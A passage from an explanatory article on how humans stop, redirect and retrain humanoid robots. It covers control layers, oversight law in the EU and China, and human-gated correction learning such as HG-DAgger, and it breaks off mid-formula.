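# Human correction of humanoid robots and whether oversight survives autonomy

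## Humanoid robots and how people control them

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Waseda University in Japan completed the first full-scale one, WABOT-1, in 1972. Engineers programmed the early machines largely by hand. Recent humanoids increasingly run on a learned *policy*, the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers train the policy on recorded examples, so none of them has written down what the arm will do when a mug is ten centimetres from its usual place.

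People who build or live with such a robot still want to be able to correct it. A *correction* is a human act that stops, redirects or lastingly changes what a robot does. *Oversight* is an ongoing arrangement in which people watch a robot, judge its behaviour and can correct it. How far people can correct or oversee a robot depends first on what kind of machine it is.

### What counts as a humanoid

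*Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) defines a humanoid as a robot that walks on two legs and has a torso with a head or neck that carries sensors, two arms that can work together, and hands that can turn an object within the grip. It treats machines that fall short of this, such as an upper body on a fixed stand or on wheels, as variants. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body that compiles sales statistics, does not require legs. Its criteria are a human-like appearance and autonomous operation in an environment designed for humans, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. China's industry ministry also includes autonomy in its draft definition, which covers AI-driven "intelligent terminals" with human-like forms and capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at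 least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

Prather and Keller (2025) decline to define "humanoid" in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the work of a study group at the engineering association IEEE. They argue that requiring any particular feature, such as a head or two legs, makes the category too narrow to be useful, while admitting every robot with some human-like feature makes it too wide. They prefer to classify all robots by capability. Their example scale for mobility starts with robots fixed to the floor, followed by robots that stand safely with the power off, robots that balance only under active control, robots that also take steps, and, at the top, robots that can grasp a handrail to steady themselves.

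The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a safety standard in committee draft whose title refers to "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robots rather than humanoids. A *dynamically stable robot* stays upright only while its motors actively balance it. The draft covers four-legged walkers and machines that balance on two wheels, but presumably not a human-shaped torso on a broad wheeled base. According to the proposal text at BSI, the British standards body, a new standard is needed because the existing ones for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not deal with the hazards of machines that must balance. The draft excludes robots in homes and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control.

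The engineers' term is more useful for studying correction. The average humanoid in the database behind Prather and Keller's report is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, so it matters a good deal how it moves or falls when somebody presses stop.

### From instruction to motor

A humanoid's software has layers, and the lower layers run faster. *OpenHLM* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-level arrangement that several recent systems share.

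The top level of control is either a trained model or a person. The model is a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. The person is a teleoperator, who controls the robot directly from a distance (*teleoperation*). Either one sends a command for the whole body, typically about 10 times a second (10 Hz). In OpenHLM, the model's command consists of 34 numbers, 32 for the body and two for the grippers.

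A balance controller receives these commands and works out a target position for each joint, typically 50 times a second. Below it, motor loops run far faster still and push each joint towards its target. The usual rule is proportional-derivative control:

$$\tau = K_p(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque at the joint, $q^{*}$ the target angle, $q$ the measured angle and $\dot{q}$ the joint's speed. The first term acts like a spring and the second like a damper, and the constants $K_p$ and $K_d$ set how stiffly the joint keeps to its target angle when an object or a person is in the way.

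The layers often sit on separate hardware. *Fauna Sprout* (Fauna Robotics Team, 2026) describes Sprout, a small humanoid whose main computer handles perception and planning and sends motion commands to embedded motor controllers. The controllers run the time-critical control loops themselves, so a busy main computer cannot delay those loops. A safety subsystem on its own processors enforces limits on the robot even when the application software has failed.

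A person can step in at each layer, though the options differ a lot.

| Layer | Output | Typical rate | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The task in words | Once per task | Reword or withdraw it |
| Task model or teleoperator | A command for the whole body | About 10 Hz | Replace the model and steer |
| Balance controller | A target for each joint | About 50 Hz | Ask for another posture or mode; steering joint by joint is too fast for anyone |
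| Motor loops | Torque | Far faster | Cap forces in advance, or cut the power |

The second row is the most important because the model and the teleoperator send the same kind of command, so a person can take the model's place while the layers underneath keep working as before. A *takeover* is the moment when a person takes control from the model in a robot that was acting on its own. Many papers call this an intervention.

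How much the person can then do depends on the equipment. Hu and colleagues compared three teleoperation interfaces. The first tracked the operator's head and wrists to drive the arms, while a separate controller moved the legs based only on a walking speed and a body height. The second also tracked the head and wrists, but used a joystick for walking and a planner to generate the leg movements. The third used a motion-capture suit to transmit the operator's whole posture. Only the suit could handle all three test tasks, and policies trained on its recordings reached 80 to 87 percent average progress over five trials of each task. The other two interfaces could not make the robot press a bin pedal with its foot, because neither gave the operator direct control of the feet. In an emergency, an operator with a headset and a joystick would likewise have no direct way to lift the robot's foot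 off somebody's toes.

Some designs have no such middle layer. *Fauna Sprout* contrasts layered systems with monolithic ones, in which a single policy handles perception and reasoning and drives the actuators directly. That leaves fewer places between the instruction and the motors where a person can intervene.

### Four ways to deliver a cup of tea

Suppose a humanoid has to fetch a cup of tea from a kitchen counter and give it to someone in an armchair.

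In teleoperation, an operator in another room wears the suit and a headset, and the robot's arm follows hers. The task model is inactive, but the balance controller still runs on its own because nobody can keep a legged robot upright by sending ten commands a second. Hu and colleagues got the best mix of smooth walking and accurate hand movement when their controller looked 0.2 seconds ahead along the commanded motion, but this adds lag for a live operator. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 10 cm, about the width of a cup, in that time.

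Under step approval, the robot proposes each step, such as walking to the counter or gripping the cup, and waits for a person to approve it. The person approves the plan but not the exact way the wrist will turn as the robot carries it out, and most spills would happen during that movement.

In *supervised autonomy*, the robot acts alone and a person steps in only for exceptions. The operator watches the robot on a screen, perhaps alongside several others, and takes over if, for example, a cup it is holding begins to tilt.

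With no supervision, nobody has the job of watching the robot at any point in the trip. The only person present is the one in the armchair, who may be untrained or frail. Whether she can influence the robot depends on its design, and Prather and Keller offer another scale for this. At the lowest level, people can affect the task only before it starts. Higher up, they can send commands through an external interface during the task, and above that they can use a set menu of spoken commands or gestures. At the highest level, they can talk to the robot as they would to a person.

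Engineers and lawyers use three shorthand terms for these arrangements. A person is *in the loop* if the robot cannot proceed unless she acts, as in teleoperation and step approval. She is *on the loop* if the robot proceeds by itself while she watches and can intervene, as in supervised autonomy. She is *out of the loop* if the robot acts and nobody is in a position to intervene in time.

The labels apply to one layer of control at one moment, but they are easily misapplied to a whole robot. A teleoperator is in the loop for the robot's arm but out of it for its balance. During a single delivery, a robot might start under supervised autonomy, need a person to take over at the kitchen door, and finish on its own. Even when people are out of the loop, they can still correct the robot later by studying the recording and retraining the policy.

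### The stages of a robot's life

That last possibility widens the subject from a single delivery to the robot's whole life: conception, data collection and training, testing, deployment, updates and retirement. People make corrections, or make later corrections easier, at every stage.

Designers choose the robot's body at conception. Sprout, for example, is 1.07 m tall and weighs 22.7 kg, and software caps its fingertip grip force at 12 newtons. Operators don't have to remember to enforce either choice. Data collection and training come next. Liu and colleagues divide training into pre-training for broad competence, mid-training for a particular domain, and post-training to adapt the robot to the people around it. Much of the data comes from teleoperation, so the robot learns its operators' habits. Hu and colleagues used 40 demonstrations per task by default.

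Testing has to happen on the real robot, because a developer who looks only at recordings could easily ship the worse of two models. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned one model that had already been trained on data from other robots and another that had been trained only on images and text. On held-out recordings, the two made almost the same errors in predicting movements. On the robot, the first averaged 91 percent task progress and the second 60 percent.

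Once deployed, the robot works among people who took no part in its development. Later updates replace its policy but not its body, and they can undo behaviour that people had already tested and corrected, so testing before the first sale is not enough. Eventually someone has to take the robot out of service and decide what happens to its recordings and to copies of its policy in other robots.

### Where humanoids work at the end of 2026

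Counts of humanoid robots vary by source. For 2025, IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports about 7,000 full-size humanoids, defined as those taller than 140 cm. According to Reuters, this count excludes consumer and military humanoids. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* cites a Xinhua figure of 14,400 humanoids shipped that year by Chinese makers alone. Small models and consumer sales probably explain part of the gap.

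The 2026 figures are much larger but no more consistent. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts worldwide shipments at just over 22,000. The research firm IDC estimates nearly 25,000, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee claims more than 40,000 from China alone. That exceeds Counterpoint's worldwide count for nine months, which Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives as a little above 38,000. A safe estimate is tens of thousands of new robots in 2026, nearly all of them Chinese.

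Far fewer do regular work. In Counterpoint's first-half figures, entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data took over 60 percent of shipments. Manufacturing took 13 percent, or roughly 2,900 robots, and warehousing and logistics took 5 percent, or roughly 1,100. Services drove the growth in the third quarter. Vedomosti reports that the maker AGIBOT expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of the year. It also reports that a project by Galbot and the delivery company Meituan to put robots in pharmacies has moved from pilot to daily operation, which is about the clearest case of regular work in any of these reports. Most projects in factories and logistics are still experimental. In the Reuters report, IFR's secretary general describes carmakers running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per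 plant.

According to the Chinese committee's more optimistic report, the sector has moved past small trials into routine deployment. Other evidence from China casts doubt on this. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives the same shipment figure but places the robots on "trial factory lines". The industry ministry launched an initiative in June that targets regular deployment in representative settings by the end of 2026, which suggests that it does not consider this already achieved. IFR expects no mass adoption of humanoids in the near or medium term, either as universal factory helpers or in private households.

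IFR's September release describes most current applications as specialised and often in need of human teleoperation. There are exceptions. Kommersant's *IFR* mentions a robot at the battery maker CATL that took over a connector-fitting step from human workers with more than 99 percent accuracy. It also mentions a claim by the American company Figure AI that several of its robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours without operator intervention. Both jobs are narrow and repetitive. Figure shipped only dozens of robots in the first half of the year, according to IDC data in Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*. None of the shipment counts records how many hours a robot worked alone and how many with a person at the controls, which would be more useful for judging oversight.

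### What a correction has to achieve

In the armchair example, the robot tips the cup as it leans over, and someone tries to correct it. Their success depends on five conditions.

1. The correction must change later behaviour. If an operator levels the cup today and the robot tips it again tomorrow, she has only done the robot's work for it.
2. Someone or something must notice the trouble in time. This can be a person, or a *runtime monitor*, software separate from the policy that checks the robot's behaviour while it acts.
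3. The robot must be able to reach a *safe state*, a condition it can hold without endangering anyone. On two legs, with the power off, it may have none.
4. The robot's software must not work against the correction. *Corrigibility* is the disposition of an AI system to accept correction or shutdown without doing so.
5. Someone must answer for the outcome, including for a scald that nobody intended.

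*Correctability* is the property of a robot, and of the organisation behind it, that makes such corrections possible and effective. A teleoperated robot more easily meets the second condition because its operator is already looking at the cup. It is still unclear whether a humanoid can meet all five conditions once its owner stops paying an operator to watch.

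## The requirement that a humanoid stay correctable from design to retirement

Laws and ethical codes tend to state this requirement in a single phrase, such as "human oversight" or "human control". These phrases cover at least the ability to stop the robot, to redirect it during a task, and to change its behaviour permanently. A robot may allow one of these but not the others.

Suppose a care home buys a humanoid to carry tea to its residents. When a nurse presses the red button on its chest, the robot sets the cup on the nearest surface, crouches and holds still. But the maker froze the policy before the sale, and the robot keeps no recordings and has no way to receive new software. Each day it leans over an armchair with the cup tilted, and the nurse stops it. After a month she has pressed the button thirty times and it has worked every time, but the robot still tilts the cup as it did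 on the first day.

The nurse could also redirect the robot if she had a tablet that let her send it back to the counter or have it leave the cup on a side table. That would correct today's tea delivery without changing how the robot handles later ones. Conversely, a maker could collect recordings every night and retrain the policy on them, while nobody in the room has any way to halt the robot.

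Different people have these three abilities. Anyone within reach should be able to stop the robot. Only someone who knows the controls and can tell what the robot is attempting can redirect it. To make a lasting change to its behavior, engineers need the recordings, a way to test a new policy and authority over the software, and they may need weeks. The claim that a human can correct the robot therefore means little unless it specifies who can do so and how quickly.

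Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human corrections by when they take effect. Synchronous correction, such as stopping or redirecting a robot, changes the act in progress. Asynchronous correction follows a review of logs or recordings and changes later acts. Anticipatory correction sets limits in advance, which people then revise based on what the system does. Lasting change is asynchronous or anticipatory. In their example, a self-driving car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person can still adjust the distance at which it brakes. Similarly, a care home might lower the speed at which its robot approaches an armchair. Baum and Laux count such a setting as correction rather than design only if people can revisit it during the system's life.

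Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* that a robot still affects the space around it after it is turned off. A humanoid that stops in a doorway, for example, can block someone in a wheelchair.

### Why the demand starts at conception

The argument for dealing with correction at the drawing board has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Designers cannot foresee everything a learned policy will do.
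2. Some faults will therefore first appear in use, and people will have to correct them there.
3. Early design choices determine which corrections are possible later.
4. Those choices become more expensive to change once robots are in use.
5. Designers should therefore build in the means of correction before they know what will need correcting.

In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) support the first premise by rejecting the common assumption that a policy trained on safe data will behave safely. They argue that more data reduces the risk of unsafe actions but doesn't remove it, and gives no formal guarantee in surroundings that keep changing. The premise is narrower than it sounds, though, because designers can still foresee the kinds of hazard a robot poses. A designer can't predict which cup the robot will drop, but she can predict that it will drop some and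 that a 66 kg machine will hurt anyone it lands on. She should account for such hazards even though the software is unpredictable.

The second premise follows from the first if makers sell the robots. The third involves the most engineering, because at least six early choices matter.

A robot's strength and weight determine how much harm it can do before anyone reacts, and a software update can't reduce its weight. A force cap in software, like the one on Sprout's grip, is easier to revise, but a later update could also raise it. A stop circuit on its own processor is hard to add after the sale because someone has to open the robot and rewire it. Logging determines whether engineers can find out why the cup tipped, and turning it on after the first accident won't recover the data from that accident. The update channel determines whether a repair reaches every robot or only those that a technician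 visits. Finally, a maker derives its policy from a large pre-trained network called the base model. If it licenses that model from another company, it may be able to fine-tune the model but not inspect the data behind it or fix a flaw at its source.

The fourth premise is known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody can foresee the need for change, and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Humanoids would become harder and more expensive to change as suppliers tool up for a particular hand, buyers rearrange rooms and train staff, and each fault is repeated in thousands of robots.

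Lemaignan and colleagues similarly warn that companies may develop the technology a long way without studying how people interact with it, and then have to rework it awkwardly and probably ineffectively. They also find that makers are standardising humanoid hardware faster than the software that controls it. Much of that software is still built like a proof of concept. Makers seldom document how they will maintain it or deliver security updates, and they often reuse the same code in factories, eldercare and classrooms without systematic validation.

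The premise is weakest for software. A maker with an update channel can replace a policy overnight, years after the sale. Araiza-Illan and colleagues note that such over-the-air updates can significantly change how a car drives. Most of the cost of a late change is then in testing the new policy, which can be considerable but is far less than the cost of replacing an arm. The Collingridge argument therefore applies most strongly to the body, the stop circuit, the sensors, the logging hardware and the update channel itself, and gives much less reason to settle the details of the policy early.

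Nobody has to guess the fault correctly for the conclusion to hold. Let $c$ be the cost per robot of fitting some means of correction in the factory, $r$ the cost of retrofitting it, and $p$ the probability that it will turn out to be necessary. Fitting it early is cheaper on average if

$$c < p\,r$$

If a separate stop processor cost $150 to install in the factory and $3,000 to retrofit (both figures are invented), it would be worth including if the chance of needing it exceeded 5 percent. Counting injuries that happen before the retrofit would lower that threshold. However, a small company may have to choose among dozens of such provisions because it can't afford them all. Collingridge advised people deciding in ignorance to prefer options whose errors are easy to find and reverse.

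### Do early rules freeze immature designs?

Even if designers should act early, early regulation can lock in a bad design. Cutting the power has long been the basic way to stop a factory robot arm, which is bolted to the floor. If a law required the same method for humanoids, they would fall over when stopped while walking. It is also unclear whether today's designs are the ones worth regulating. Lemaignan and colleagues count few concrete uses for humanoids so far, and a rule written for a general household helper might fit badly if the successful product is a wheeled robot that handles bins.

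Defenders of early rules can reply that a rule may set the goal and leave the method open. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, provides for a stop button "or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. An engineer may meet this requirement by cutting the power, having the robot crouch, or in some way nobody has invented yet.

This answers the objection, but an open goal is much harder for an inspector to check than a specific requirement, such as a button of a given size. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) argue in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete, testable standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant, and that auditors working after the fact can justify almost any form of oversight as the best one possible.

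### From principles to a life cycle

Ethicists and engineers asked for correctable robots well before legislators did. In 2010 a British group of researchers from technology, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted five rules, which the research council EPSRC put online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) formally published them in *Principles of robotics*. The group began by rejecting Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which command robots to obey people and not harm them. It argued that real rules must address the humans who design, sell and use robots.

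The group mentioned off-switches as something to consider during design, although their example, a care robot that records someone around the clock, concerns privacy. They deleted a phrase that would have let makers or owners give robots "self-defence" capabilities. A robot that shocked anyone who grabbed it would be hard to stop. They also proposed that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars. Their first reason was that people will want to stop a robot that is causing harm, and their second was compensation.

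The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) went further. Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive, but the resolution itself was not binding. A month earlier, Silicon Republic had reported that the committee version included advice that designers build in opt-out mechanisms, or kill switches, to take a robot offline. The annex to the resolution also contains a lesser-known idea, reversibility, under which engineers should program a robot so that a user can undo its last action or a series of actions. This is close to the second ability, redirecting during a task, but it helps only when an action can be undone, so it would work for a cup put on the wrong table but not for spilled tea.

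Neither text covers lasting change in much depth, but the later literature does, because it treats responsibility as continuing throughout a robot's life. *LEADOR*, a 2021 method for designing social robots together with their future users, cites the Foundation for Responsible Robotics for the view that responsible robotics begins before anyone builds the robot. It proposes letting non-roboticists help shape the robot's automation, so that a nurse could object to the tilted cup before the robot is sold. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) defines responsible robotics as covering design, manufacture, operation, repair and end-of-life recycling.

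Araiza-Illan and colleagues turn this into a procedure. Their roadmap, which came out of a 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, divides a robot's life into five phases: design and manufacture, preparation for deployment, updates, operation, and maintenance. They define accountability as the capacity to trace decisions, actions and changes back to specific actors. In the update phase, that means deciding who may alter the hardware and software, including whether third parties or users may, and how to verify changes delivered remotely.

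Before a robot enters a public space, they want an independent organisation to carry out seven checks:

- inspecting the robot by eye and ear, both switched off and running
- testing it in practice under normal and abnormal conditions
- comparing measured values with the specified limits
- reviewing the circuit diagrams
- reviewing the software
- reviewing the risk assessment
- reviewing the documents

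None of the seven specifically tests whether a person can correct the robot, though the practical tests under abnormal conditions could include such a test.

Retirement gets the least attention. Araiza-Illan and colleagues discuss it mainly in terms of waste, repair and fairness. Correction is harder when a robot stays in use after its maker stops supporting it. Lemaignan and colleagues describe most humanoid platforms as proprietary and closed, so even a minor failure can require the manufacturer's help. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, its robots may keep operating even though nobody can change their policy, which leaves every owner in the position of the nurse with the red button. A requirement that runs to retirement would have to specify who takes over the update channel or when the robot must leave service.

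### What the binding rules ask of a human overseer

Since 2023 governments have moved from principles to law and formal standards. Four instruments matter most for humanoids.

| Instrument | Applies from | What it asks of a human overseer | Can an inspector test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | The stop, easily; the overseer's effectiveness, only through costly trials |
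| EU Machinery Regulation | January 2027, as adopted | Act on alerts; stop the machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position | The functions, yes; which robots count as "self-evolving" is open to dispute |
| China's first six national humanoid standards | 1 April 2027 | Nothing specific in the main requirements | Yes, largely through numerical thresholds |
| China's draft guideline of August 2026 | Draft; standards due by 2028 | Nothing specific yet | Not until the standards exist |

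#### The AI Act

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems. A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
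- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

The last two items correspond to redirecting and stopping. The Act covers lasting change mainly in other articles, such as those on risk management and on a provider's duty to take corrective action.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models the penalties that courts could enforce for failed oversight, points out that a human's presence alone does not satisfy Article 14, because the human must be able to override the system. It adds that Article 26 requires the deployer, here the care home, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. A night porter who has never seen the robot move would presumably not qualify, even if he could reach the button.

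Baum and Laux add that approving every step is not oversight either. Someone who must click "approve" before each movement is part of the process, and she may click without looking. They define an overseer as a person who is systematically prepared to monitor operations, and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

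Under the EU AI Act, a humanoid is high-risk only if its AI falls into one of two categories. The first is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, and monitoring and rating staff, but not carrying tea. The second is AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, if those laws require a third party to assess the product. Machinery was among those products when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

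On this reading, a robot's AI could be high-risk if a learned model decides when the robot must slow down for a nearby person, but might not be if the model only controls how the robot grips cups and a conventional safety system surrounds it. This gives makers a reason to keep learned software out of safety functions. Doing so may be good engineering, but it would also leave some robots with very capable policies outside Article 14.

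According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Annex III duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for the Annex I duties. For now, no humanoid in Europe is subject to a binding duty under Article 14. Because the Omnibus amended the Act, a maker should check the current Annex I before assuming that Article 14 applies directly to its machine.

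*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists checks that an assessor might run to test compliance. Some concern paperwork or simple functions, such as whether the organisation has defined its oversight arrangements or whether users can enable and disable the AI. Another check, whether operators can actually supervise the system and intervene when necessary, requires testing people with a moving robot.

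Langer and colleagues describe a range of ways to assess whether oversight is effective. At one end is a checklist, with items such as "there is a stop button" or "the overseer has received adequate training". A checklist takes little effort, but oversight can pass it without anyone having seen it work. At the other end is an experiment in which overseers watch a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice errors, intervene when they should and override correctly. An experiment tests whether oversight works, but it needs specialists, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat it after an update or a change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and moving to experiments where the answers are unclear.

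A rough calculation gives an idea of the expense. Suppose an assessor stages $n$ independent faults, such as a cup that begins to tilt, and the overseer catches every one. The largest miss rate $m$ that is still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If she catches all of 30 staged faults, the test therefore shows only that she misses fewer than about one in ten. To show that she misses fewer than one in a hundred, she would have to catch all of about 300. A care home could not reasonably repeat a test that large after every update, but a maker might run one for each model, with overseers who resemble its customers' staff.

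#### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) governs machines in general, and comes closer than the AI Act to describing a robot's supervisor. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the farm-machinery association CEMA, summarises the new rules for autonomous mobile machines, which allow for a supervisor who monitors the machine in autonomous mode. The machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. It must also travel safely within a defined working area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. An inspector can test all of this fairly directly by triggering an alert, pressing stop and watching where the robot goes.

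The Regulation adds further requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which roughly means behaviour that changes through learning. The maker's risk assessment must cover how the behaviour may develop after the sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and record data on safety-related decisions, which must be kept for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times, so that it remains inherently safe. This last clause is the closest EU law comes to the requirement in this section's title, but it doesn't specify the kind of correction. Retraining a policy can take weeks, so "at all times" can hardly refer to lasting change. The natural reading is that it must be possible to stop and redirect the machine, and the nurse's robot might well meet that requirement.

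Makers can also dispute whether the clause applies to them. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the Regulation contains no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, and thinks the term covers much more than many technologists assume. A robot that keeps learning in the customer's building clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a robot qualifies if its maker trained the policy once and then froze it, or if it receives a new frozen policy every month.

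According to a European Parliament summary, the Regulation requires third-party assessment for six higher-risk categories of machinery, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning.

The Regulation also limits what a maker may demand of the supervisor. Under the ergonomics clause that Certifico reproduces, makers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A humanoid that is safe only while someone watches a screen all afternoon would be hard to reconcile with this clause, even if the person could stay attentive.

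#### China's standards

China has taken a different approach with its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. E Lei, who leads standards work at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the motion-control standard, explains them in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Five set technical requirements for the general framework, perception, planning, motion control and manipulation. The sixth specifies a simulation platform on which different companies can run the same tests.

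Under the standards, a robot must update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second and work out its whole-body movement within 20 milliseconds. On level ground and without a load, its top stable walking speed must be at least 1 metre per second. Using one arm, it must successfully grasp rigid objects in at least 90 percent of attempts, and objects that deform or break easily in at least 85 percent. The recommended maximum speed near people is 0.5 metres per second. E Lei describes the thresholds as minimum requirements and says the standards give direction without restricting the variety of technical approaches.

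These requirements are easy to test, and almost all of them concern performance. In Beijing Daily's account, none covers human oversight, such as what an overseer must be able to see or how she takes control. A robot could miss one rigid cup in ten and still comply, so someone would still have to correct it often. The speed limit of 0.5 metres per second helps the overseer indirectly, because a robot two metres away takes four seconds to reach her. That is long enough to step aside or shout, and perhaps to reach a button.

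Oversight may be added later. The industry ministry's draft guideline, open for comment from 25 August to 23 September 2026, proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028 and their adoption by more than 200 companies. Xinhua reports that the standards would cover safety governance, ethical requirements, social-impact assessments and a method for grading capabilities. The draft also proposes unique identifiers for robots, which would provide part of what the British group wanted from its register. It allows "dynamic updates" to the framework, which partly addresses the worry about freezing immature designs.

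An earlier Chinese standard system had already addressed the life cycle. Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* describes six components, including application standards for development, operation and maintenance, and safety and ethics standards that cover the entire industrial life cycle. The system is a plan for organising standards, so how much control it gives a person in the room with a robot will depend on the individual standards that follow.

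### A dispute over safety at the design stage

Until these rules apply, much depends on general product law and on a maker's own safety staff. In November 2025, Figure AI's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in a federal court in California. Figure is the American company behind the parcel-sorting claim in the previous section. According to CNBC, Gruendel alleges that Figure dismissed him that September, days after his most direct and best-documented safety complaints. He says he had warned executives that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also alleges that Figure showed prospective investors a safety plan, then gutted it in the same month that the funding round closed.

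Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court.

A complaint presents one side's case and proves nothing by itself. If the allegations are true, the company weakened its safety plan when a robot's strength and stop functions are cheapest to change. Even if they are false, Figure has little public evidence to rebut them, because the dispute is about internal plans and warnings. An independent check before release, like the one Araiza-Illan and colleagues recommend, would have given both sides a dated record of what the robot could do and what the company had promised to do about it.

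## How human takeovers change a robot's behaviour

When an operator takes over a robot and levels a tilting cup, the takeover itself changes the robot's behaviour only for that delivery. If the software records her correction, engineers can train the next policy on it, and the robot may stop tilting cups. This works because takeovers provide examples that ordinary demonstrations lack.

### How small errors grow

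Skilled operators rarely tilt a cup, so nearly all their demonstrations show it upright. A policy trained to imitate them will still make occasional small errors. Suppose the hand closes a centimetre too low and the cup leans. The training data contains very few leaning cups, so the policy's next movement is less reliable and may tilt the cup further. Engineers call this process *covariate shift*, or drift, in which the robot's own errors lead it into situations that nobody demonstrated, where it makes more errors.

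Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad drift can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error at any one step while the robot is in familiar situations, and $T$ the number of steps in the task. In the worst case the robot never recovers from its first error, so an error at step $t$ costs all the steps from $t$ to the end. The expected number of lost steps is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

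The expected number of lost steps grows with the square of the task's length, $T$, and is usually described as "of order $\varepsilon T^2$". Fetching tea takes about 100 seconds, or 1,000 steps at ten commands a second. If the policy errs once in 10,000 steps ($\varepsilon = 0.0001$), it loses about 50 steps per delivery on average, though the rounder $\varepsilon T^2$ gives 100. Roughly one delivery in ten contains an error, and such a delivery loses half its steps on average. A trip twice as long would lose four times as many steps overall.

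In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. The robot attempts the task with its current policy, and an expert labels every situation it reached with the action she would have taken. Engineers add these labels to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. Under the method's assumptions, the expected loss is then of order

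$$u\,\varepsilon\,T$$

where $u$ is the most that a single error can cost if the expert acts from then on. If $u$ is one step, the same numbers give 0.1 lost steps per delivery, a thousand times less than 100.

This bound depends on the expert labelling every situation correctly and on the policy being able to match her labels across all of them. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the robot itself reaches, which may be harder than the demonstrated ones. $u$ is small only if mistakes are recoverable. A cup that falls off the counter spoils the rest of the delivery no matter who is in control, so for that error $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is again $\varepsilon T^2$.

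### The correction cycle

Labelling every situation is impractical for a humanoid because nobody can look at a picture of a leaning cup and write down the 34 numbers of a whole-body command. In 2019, Michael Kelly and colleagues proposed a more practical version, *HG-DAgger* (HG stands for "human-gated"). The expert decides when to take over and supplies the right actions by driving the robot.

1. Engineers train a first policy on demonstrations.
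2. The robot attempts the task while a person watches.
3. When she judges that it is going wrong, she takes over.
4. She brings the robot back to a state from which it can carry on, and lets go.
5. The software saves what the robot sensed during the takeover, together with her actions.
6. Engineers add these recordings to the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeMaVLA*, use this cycle for a two-armed robot that folds laundry, and write it compactly. A gate $g_t$ is 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise. The robot carries out

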